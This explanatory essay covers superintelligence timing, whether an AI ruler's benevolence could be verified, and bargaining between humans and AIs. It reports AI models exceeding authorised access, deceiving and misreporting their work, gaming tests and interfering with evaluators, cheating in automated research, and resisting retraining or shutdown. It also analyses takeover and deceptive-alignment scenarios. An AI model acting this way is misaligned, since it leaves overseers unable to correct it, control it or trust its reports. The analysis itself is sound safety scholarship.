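War, disease or an asteroid could kill everyone before advanced AI arrives, which is a reason to hurry if an aligned superintelligence could prevent such disasters. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, stresses that a world without superintelligence is also unsafe, so people have to choose between dangerous paths.

How strongly this supports haste depends on the size of the danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. That leaves about 6.7 points for everything else, including disasters that permanently ruin civilisation without killing everyone. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, waiting ten years would add about 0.7 points, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the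 risk from AI by more than that.

Other estimates of the background risk are lower. Growiec and Prettner report that in February 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9%, with AI accounting for about 8 of those percentage points. Growiec and Prettner also think humanity would probably last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural hazards. Nuclear and biological weapons might cut that time to a tenth or a hundredth.

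The background risk might rise during the wait, because AI too weak to prevent an attack might still help someone design a virus. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply when advanced AI is nearly ready, they are more likely to rise than to fall. But even at three times Ord's rate, a ten-year wait would add only about 2 percentage points of extinction risk. That is a weak reason to hurry unless the wait is very long or does little to make AI safer. A more urgent reason is that about 170,000 people die every day even without a catastrophe.

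### Bostrom's model of timing

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when:

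(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

People would gain on average from a launch at any risk of extinction below about 97%. For someone who thought a year under AI rule only 60% as good as a year today, the limit would be about 95%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The prospect of a very long life therefore matters much more than who would be in charge.

Waiting might be better than either launching now or never launching, because safety research could reduce the risk. The delay that gives people the longest life expectancy is:

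delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1 in 40, and m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should not wait.

Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year makes the launch about 2 percentage points safer. It also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but since a launch today would have only an 80% chance of success, the loss is about 2 points. The two almost cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, the first year's research removes 5 points, and the best delay is 9.4 years. The risk at launch is then still about 19%.

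*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following delays when the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| A year of life counts 3% less for each year it lies in the future | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
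| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The rate of safety progress makes a larger difference. With an initial risk of 80% and the assumptions in the last row, the best delay is under two years if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, and almost 32 years if it removes 1%. If research removes none, the best choice is never to launch.

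Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then test it directly. He suggests moving quickly until that point and pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. People who are old, ill or poor have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable do. Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, and warns that a badly designed pause could move research to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

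The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Bostrom's paper "highly disappointing" in *AI #156 Part 2*, under the heading "A Very Bad Paper". The paper's 97% limit is easy to criticize. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives would then score the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch, so average life expectancy is a poor guide to which risks are acceptable.

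Bostrom compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But a patient can refuse surgery, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who would rather live out a normal life. The comparison is also weaker if another treatment is available, and Bostrom accepts that much longer delays could make sense if ordinary medicine or specialised AI defeated ageing first. MIRI's proposed halt would allow specialised medical AI, so this research could continue.

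### Growiec and Prettner's model of risk and growth

Growiec and Prettner consider wealth instead of length of life. They calculate the chance of doom as:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over decision-making. The chance that its goals are wrong from the start is p₃. If they are right at first, p₄ is the chance that they later turn out to be flawed and nobody can correct them. With made-up values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25, the chance of doom is 18%, with 9 percentage points from AIs whose goals were wrong from the start and 9 from AIs that seemed benevolent when they took over.

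They assume that consumption grows by 1.75% a year if humans stay in charge, and by between 5% and 40% a year if an aligned AI takes over, because slow human decisions no longer hold the economy back. Their calculation gives self-government no value of its own, so these assumptions make benevolent AI rule the best outcome. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake should accept less risk than the calculation suggests.

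Their results depend mostly on how much people gain from becoming very rich. With a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling. The table shows the largest risk of immediate extinction that would be worth taking. The discount rate is the rate at which future welfare loses value.

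| Growth under AI | Discount rate | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 8.7% | 0.0005% |
| 30% | 3% | 45% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 88% | 0.0002% |
| 30% | 5% | 34% | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner think a risk aversion of 2 is realistic, and conclude that at 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, people should accept a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because their results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the minimum consumption needed to survive. They measure consumption in multiples of that minimum, but 47,000 looks more like a yearly income in dollars. People that rich would already be so close to the ceiling that they would have almost nothing to gain. If people start at 50 times the minimum instead, the same equations give an acceptable risk of about 1.1%, nearly a thousand times higher.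 This is still far below what people with a risk aversion of 1 would accept, so the main finding still holds.

Even people who care a great deal about becoming richer, with a risk aversion of 1, would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. If the economy grew by 30% a year, this would set their consumption back by only about seven years.

### A worked comparison

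A simple example shows how the value of each outcome and the risk of extinction combine. None of its numbers is an estimate. Suppose someone values extinction at 0, AI rule at 0.6 and shared governance at 1. If humanity builds superintelligence now, there is a 20% chance of extinction, and otherwise the AI rules:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

If humanity waits, there is a 5% chance that something else causes extinction first. If people survive the wait, research has reduced the risk from AI to 10%. If only AI rule can follow, the value of waiting is:

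0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.513

If shared governance follows half the time, survival is worth 0.8 on average, and the value of waiting is:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684

Waiting is better in both cases, but other assumptions can change the answer. In the last three rows of this table, people can survive only under AI rule.

| Assumption | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI rule can follow | 0.480 | 0.513 |
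| Shared governance follows half the time after a wait | 0.480 | 0.684 |
| The background risk is 15% | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| Research reduces the AI risk only to 18% | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| AI successors make extinction by AI worth 0.9 | 0.660 | 0.599 |

If AI rule is the only outcome that can follow, waiting is worse once the background risk passes about 11%. At the yearly rate implied by Ord's estimate, reaching that level would take about 170 years. With a background risk of 5%, waiting is better only if research reduces the AI risk below about 16%. The choice therefore depends much less on the danger of an asteroid or a nuclear war than on whether research would make AI safer.

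If AI rule is the only good outcome possible, its exact value doesn't affect whether waiting is better, as long as that value is above 0. The value does matter if waiting could lead to shared governance. Even with a background risk of 15%, a 7% chance of shared governance would be enough to make waiting better again. Waiting would lose this advantage if nobody could make shared governance work.

People who reject the usual ranking would reach different conclusions. Someone who thinks AI successors are nearly as good as shared governance has a reason to build superintelligence quickly, because an AI that killed everyone would leave successors, while a nuclear war would not. Someone who values AI rule below 0 should refuse to build superintelligence now, and should support building it later only if shared governance were likely enough to follow.

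### Future generations

The example does not count the people who would die of ordinary causes during the wait. At Bostrom's death rate, a third of the people alive today would die within about 16 years. If the outcome matters only to people who live to see it, and we ignore the value of their lives in the meantime, a 16-year wait would reduce 0.513 to 0.342 and 0.684 to 0.456. Both are below 0.48, so building now would be better.

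Counting future generations reverses this conclusion. If humanity could last a million years, a 16-year delay would take up only a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction would eliminate all of it. The choice would then depend mainly on whether waiting reduced the total risk of extinction, and in the example it does, from 20% to 14.5%. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His two papers support such different timing because only the earlier one counts future generations, which the later one leaves for another time.

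Defenders of the narrower view can argue that people who never exist miss nothing, so only deaths among the living count as a loss. But a person can want humanity to continue without thinking that unborn people are victims. Scheffler's work suggests that this wish is part of what makes many people's lives meaningful, so even someone who counts only living people has a reason to give humanity's future some weight.

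Caring about the future can also justify taking more risk. In Growiec and Prettner's model, reducing the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88% when welfare has no ceiling, because future people would also enjoy the wealth that AI created. But they compare building superintelligence with never building it, and people who wait can still have that wealth later. Concern for future generations therefore supports delaying superintelligence until it is safer much more strongly than it supports giving it up forever.

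## Whether an AI ruler's benevolence could be verified and would last

Growiec and Prettner model rule by an aligned AI and rule by a misaligned one as separate outcomes, but people would have to tell the two apart before handing over control, while they could still correct a mistake.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

MIRI's argument implies that an AI with other aims may behave as well as a benevolent one while people can still switch it off or retrain it. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that a rational AI attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. If so, years of good behaviour by an AI that had no such chance is weak evidence of how it would rule.

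Passing a test is weak evidence that an AI is benevolent if a dangerous AI would pass almost as often. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be benevolent or dangerous, and a benevolent AI would pass a test 99% of the time. If a dangerous AI would pass only 10% of the time, then by Bayes' theorem a pass raises the chance that the AI is benevolent from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.10), or about 91%. If a dangerous AI recognises the test and passes 98% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.98), or about 50.3%. A thousand similar tests might add little, since an AI that recognised one would probably recognise the rest.

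People could hand over power in stages, letting an AI run a port and then a city, and take the power back if anything went wrong. This would expose an incompetent or impatient AI, but a patient AI with other aims would wait for the last stage, the only one people could not reverse. Testers could instead trick the AI into believing it already held secure power, but a superintelligence might detect the trick, and even suspecting one would give it a reason to behave well.

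Human politicians also behave well before elections, and voters cannot read their minds. Democracies deal with this by letting voters remove politicians from office, a power people would give up in a permanent handover to an AI.

### Evidence from behaviour, training and internals

Tests of behaviour are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out, because one serious lie shows that an AI is not reliably honest, even after a thousand honest answers. An AI that believes it is being tested might also behave better to impress the testers, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after testers had told them that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four, which shows that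 people can overlook misconduct even when they have a complete record of it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Examining the data and rewards used to train an AI can show that developers created a dangerous incentive, such as rewarding answers that sounded convincing whether or not they were true. It cannot show which goal the AI acquired, because several goals can produce the same behaviour in training, which is why MIRI thinks present methods are unreliable. Training also goes wrong in ways developers do not intend. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists faults that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and exposing models' written reasoning to pressure from graders, which may teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the graders.

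Inspecting an AI's internals, meaning the patterns of activity in its network as it works, could in principle distinguish an honest AI from one that is only acting honestly, even if they behave identically. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed.

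This result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the objective, so they could check the teams' answers. Nobody could check answers this way for an AI that had developed its own aims. The model was also far less capable than a superintelligence, whose concepts people might not recognise. Even a successful inspection would show only that the AI was not hiding a plan, not that it would weigh people's interests well as a ruler.

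Developers can combine all three kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that its models have no undetected severe and pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misbehaviour, the training of the models themselves and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic considers such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together.

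The strength of the combined evidence depends on how far the four checks can fail for the same reason. If each would miss a dangerous model 30% of the time and they failed independently, the chance that all four would miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If they all missed the same models, the chance would be 30%. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies and tests advanced AI, call this the problem of aggregating correlated evidence. They warn that a safety assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if every piece of evidence in it was correct.

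### Test results from 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that the new model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised or gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

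The tests found a problem before the public used the model, but a later model's passing result will be harder to interpret. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The retrained model might become honest, or it might learn what the testers look for.

AISI had earlier tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out an unauthorised simulated cyberattack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that the model's awareness of the simulation may have affected its behaviour. The same doubt applies to good results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake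 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested.

*Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, blames such incidents on companies that train models to maximise crude measures such as user approval and task completion. It argues that there is no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. If that is right, the failures are easier to fix than a hidden wish for power. But an AI ruler would still need some measure of success. If it had learned to maximise approval, it might get people to say they were content without improving their lives.

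Anthropic's assessments of its own models are more reassuring. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August 2026, a change that its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, kept the rating at "low".

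Outsiders have only partly checked these ratings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had only Anthropic's own report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

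Even if the rating is correct, it does not show that a Claude model would be a safe ruler. Anthropic's argument relies partly on its models being unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and partly on human safeguards that would probably limit any harm. A superintelligent ruler would have those abilities, and nobody could restrain it. The argument is already becoming harder to make. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic again rated the risk "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but the model had stronger covert abilities than its predecessors and weakened some of the supporting claims. thezvi tentatively agreed with the rating.

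Anthropic goes further in the filing for its share sale, warning that models have tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate them, so assessments of their safety could be too positive, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely this is, but the incidents it mentions did happen.

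### Automated alignment research

The most hopeful result of 2026 concerns repairing faults rather than detecting them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten faults to reduce in smaller models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Teams of five AI researchers worked as follows:

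1. They surveyed earlier research on the fault.
2. Each proposed a training method, which a separate AI checked for cheating.
3. Each trained the target model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the result on several tests of the fault and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.
5. They read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The program scored each test by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

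share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean across tests, so a method that fixed one test completely but left another unchanged scored zero. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the AI researchers had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

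Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the AI result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The faults became less common but did not disappear. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only about 23% to 29% of the gap. The AI researchers also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported method.

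The study shows that AI can help fix a fault once people have a good test for it. People have no reliable test for the fault that matters most in a ruler, a hidden intention to behave differently once it holds power. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their automated researchers have nothing to improve against when a fault has no test. Bowkis and colleagues add that automated researchers working on questions that people judge badly may learn to produce the errors reviewers are least likely to catch, even if they have no wish to deceive anyone.

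### Whether benevolence would last

An AI that really was benevolent when it took power would have a reason to stay that way. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI will usually protect its goals from change. A devoted parent would likewise refuse a drug that removed their love for their children. But an AI can want to preserve its goals and still fail. Its understanding of "human welfare" might shift as it learned, or it might build a more capable successor whose goals turned out slightly different.

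Bowkis and colleagues describe how such a succession might work. People first establish that one AI is not scheming. That AI helps them produce evidence about the next AI, which then helps them assess the one after that, and so on up to superintelligence. In an early test of one such step, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

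Small risks add up over a long succession of AIs. If each new AI has a 1% chance of acquiring dangerous goals that its predecessor misses, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 generations is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the risk halves with each generation because the AIs get better at checking, the total stays below 2% however many generations follow. The outcome therefore depends on whether AIs get better at checking their successors faster than the successors get harder to check.

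The generations could also follow one another quickly. According to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. A benevolent ruler could slow the succession or refuse to build a successor, if no rival forced it to compete.

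An AI ruler whose goals never changed could preserve moral errors for ever. If someone had built an AI in 1750 to uphold the morality of Europe's rulers, it might still be protecting slavery. People corrected that error because the enslaved rebelled, and campaigners could criticise the law and eventually change it. An AI ruler could try to leave room for such corrections by following people's views as they developed, but it would also control the schools and news that shape those views. If it was wrong about something, it might sincerely teach everyone the same mistake, and nobody else would have the power to overrule it.

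### The record of human autocrats

Economists have measured some of the effects of unaccountable human rule. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or accident. They tested whether economic growth changed more from the years before each death to the years after than it normally does between such periods. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy, so if growth shifts afterwards, the change of leader is a likely cause.

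Jones and Olken found that leaders affected economic growth mainly in autocracies, with no clear effect in democracies. A one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. China's economy, for example, grew far faster after Mao Zedong's death in 1976 than it had under him.

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) compared types of government rather than individual rulers, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after a recession, so in a simple comparison the recovery would look like an effect of democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore adjusted for each country's recent economic history and for lasting differences between countries. They also estimated the effect from regional waves of democratisation, which depend less on any one country's economy. They estimated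 that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% after 25 years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

The studies suggest that democracies do better than autocracies on average, but that an unusually good autocrat may do better than a typical democracy for a while. A defender of AI rule can argue that a benevolent AI would be a better autocrat than any human.

Many of the reasons autocrats govern badly are human motives, such as greed and vanity, that a benevolent AI would lack. Acemoglu and colleagues link democracy's advantage partly to greater investment in schooling and health, which a benevolent AI could provide without an election. Frightened officials also give autocrats false information. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, officials reported harvests that did not exist, but an AI could measure the crops itself.

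A ruler's quality has been found to matter more when fewer people can restrain the ruler. This finding does not depend on human motives, so it applies even more strongly to an AI that nobody can restrain. The benefit of being able to change rulers also applies to AI rule. Mao's successors could abandon his policies because he died, but an AI need not die. The human record therefore gives little reason to expect a truly benevolent AI to govern badly, but it suggests that a mistake about the AI's benevolence would be more harmful.

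Economic growth would also be a worse measure of an AI's rule than of a human's. Human rulers have needed workers and taxpayers, so growth has usually helped some of their subjects. An economy run by robots could grow enormously while people received nothing.

### A human ruler with an obedient AI

If people cannot verify an AI's benevolence, they might prefer a human to rule through an AI that only obeys. They would then have to trust the AI to be obedient and the human to be good. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a human who seized power with AI would be worse than an AI that seized power for itself.

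Davidson observes that current AIs are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward AIs only for good conduct and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members. But he points out that an AI or a human who seizes power is unlikely to be typical.

AIs could be better than humans on average and still make worse usurpers. Suppose humans score 50 for moral goodness on average with a standard deviation of 10, while AIs score 70 with a standard deviation of 30, because people know less about what AIs will value. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and only those who score below 40 seize power, the human usurpers average about 35 and the AI usurpers about 24.

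Davidson thinks this overstates the danger from AI, because seizing power depends more on a willingness to break rules than on bad aims. Developers might fail to make an AI obedient but succeed in making it care about people. He adds that humans who seize power are more likely than AIs that do to be vengeful or sadistic, and to make disastrous mistakes. He admits that future AIs may spend most of their training on tasks that reward success rather than kindness, which would make his comparison too favourable to them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

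Davidson's case for AI is stronger if people deliberately hand it power than if it seizes power, unless the AI behaved well only in order to be chosen. Seizing power would show that the AI's training had failed in at least one respect, while being chosen would not.

Some people are more hopeful about human rulers and think secure power would improve most of them. Past rulers often did harm because they feared rivals, wanted more wealth or believed flatterers. A person with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to themselves. They would also have an honest adviser and centuries to reconsider their mistakes. Most people feel some goodwill towards others, and on this view it would grow once nothing stood in its way.

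This cannot be tested against history, because no ruler's power has ever been that secure. The argument is plausible for an ordinary person but weaker for the kind of person who would win a struggle for control of superintelligence. A ruler could also order the adviser to flatter them. And a few people enjoy cruelty for its own sake, so security would not make them stop. If one possible ruler in twenty were like this, there would be a 5% risk of a permanent regime that might be worse than extinction.

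Secure power would remove many of a human's reasons to be cruel. Whether or not that would make a human ruler benevolent, the argument does not extend to an AI whose benevolence nobody has verified. Such an AI could be deceptive and act kindly only because its power is not yet secure, in which case it would have no reason to remain kind once its power was secure.

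## Whether a stronger AI would keep an agreement with humans

If people cannot verify that an AI is benevolent, they could instead try to make cooperation worthwhile for it, as they do with business partners they don't trust. The agreement might be as simple as a division of land and electricity. The AI in this argument pursues only its own goals and keeps a promise only while that serves them.

### When cooperation pays

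Suppose humans and an AI deal with each other in repeated rounds. Keeping the agreement is worth c to the AI in every round. Breaking it brings d at once, for example by seizing power stations, and p in every round afterwards, when humans no longer cooperate. The next round counts δ times as much to the AI as the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1, the round after that counts δ² times as much, and so on. The two choices are then worth:

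keeping the agreement: c + δc + δ²c + … = c ÷ (1 − δ)

breaking it now: d + δp + δ²p + … = d + δp ÷ (1 − δ)

If d is larger than p, keeping the agreement is at least as good when:

δ ≥ (d − c) ÷ (d − p)

| Situation | c | d | p | Smallest δ at which the AI cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does badly without humans | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| It does nearly as well without them | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
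| It does just as well without them | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| It does nearly as well, but humans offer it more | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| It does nearly as well, but seizing things brings it less | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.67 |

In the third row, an AI that cares even slightly less about the future than the present will break the agreement, because it loses nothing afterwards.

The discount factor δ depends on the AI's patience and on how likely it thinks the relationship is to continue. If each of ten governments had an independent 1% chance of attacking the AI in any year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 10%. Even a perfectly patient AI would then have a δ of about 0.9 a year, so one reckless government could cause an agreement to fail for all of them.

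### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

The formula treats p as fixed, but p would rise as the AI built its own robots and power stations. If everyone expects p to pass c in ten years, they also expect the AI to break the agreement around then, whatever it promises today. The political scientist James Fearon described this commitment problem between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising state would gladly promise to keep to today's terms, but its rival knows the rising state will be able to demand better ones later, so the rival may prefer to fight now.

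Suppose humans and an AI share 100 units of resources a year, and a war would permanently reduce this to 80, all of which would go to the winner. Humans would have a 70% chance of winning this year, so war is worth 56 a year to them and 24 to the AI. A lasting split of 60 to 40 would be better for both. But next year humans' chance of winning will fall to 10%. War will then be worth 72 a year to the AI, so it will accept no less than that in peace, which leaves humans 28 at most. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, going to war now is worth 56 ÷ 0.1, or 560, to humans. Peace is worth no more than 352 to them, even if the AI gives them all 100 units this year and 28 in every later year.

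Some German generals wanted war in 1914 because they expected Russia's army to become too strong for them by about 1917. An AI that expected humans to attack it for a similar reason would have a motive to hide how fast it was improving.

If the weaker party doesn't strike early, the stronger one may wait and then change the terms. Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in *Raid or Trade?* (1994) that white Americans mostly negotiated with Native Americans for land while the burden of fighting fell on the settlers themselves, and used force more often once the country had a larger standing army. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In the formula, the gold had raised d, and the government needed nothing from the Sioux that would have made p low.

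### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and governments would side with the company. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a two-player game in which attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. Human attacks include switching the AI off or retraining it.

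| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The payoffs are illustrative, but they rank in the same order as in the arms race between two rival powers, so both sides attack and get 1,000. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to destroy it has nothing more to lose.

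A legal right not to be switched off might help a little. In one version, humans still exploit the AIs but treat them better, so humans get 3,500 and obedient AIs get 1,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. But if attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and would then get less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also expect humans to withdraw a right that reduced their own payoff so much.

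Humans and an AI could both gain from contracts. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the contract. No court could enforce a promise not to attack, since a successful attacker would leave nobody to sue it. But an attack would end all future trade. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

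This count gives every future exchange full weight. With c = 3, d = 5,000 and p = 0, the formula requires a δ of at least 0.9994. With one exchange a year, even a perfectly patient AI would cooperate only if it thought the relationship had less than a 0.06% chance of ending each year. With one exchange a day, the same δ compounds to about 0.8 a year, which is much easier to reach. The proposal therefore depends on frequent trade, and Salib and Goldstein do expect billions of contracts.

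They also say that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does, but this doesn't follow from their own numbers. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading, so mutual attack remains possible and the outcome depends on trust. More valuable trade makes peace worth choosing at a higher risk of attack, but only up to a limit. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should choose it only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. If peace is worth 10,000, that limit rises to 83%.

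There is some evidence that trade between human groups makes violence less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could not have replaced each other with machines, and trade does not always prevent war even between humans. Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914.

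Property could also help because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, courts can fine AIs that own something. Fines would restore the growing penalties that Ostrom found in successful commons, but they work only while the court is stronger than the AI. Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, a wide range around the human level. People can switch off weaker AIs, and much stronger ones may need nothing from humans.

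### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would stop protecting humans if human work lost its value. Humans could still sell land and minerals, but only until the AI had bought what it wanted. They hope that human work will keep its value through comparative advantage, which can make trade worthwhile even for a party that is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 chips or repair 100 machines, while a human can design one chip or repair ten machines. The AI gives up one chip design for each machine it repairs, while a human gives up only a tenth of a design. Both therefore gain if humans do repairs for the AI in exchange for more than a tenth of a design but less than one design per repair.

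This reasoning holds only if the AI's time is scarce. If it could cheaply make more copies of itself and more robots, it would soon have enough of both to do the repairs too. People might still find work, but at wages too low to live on.

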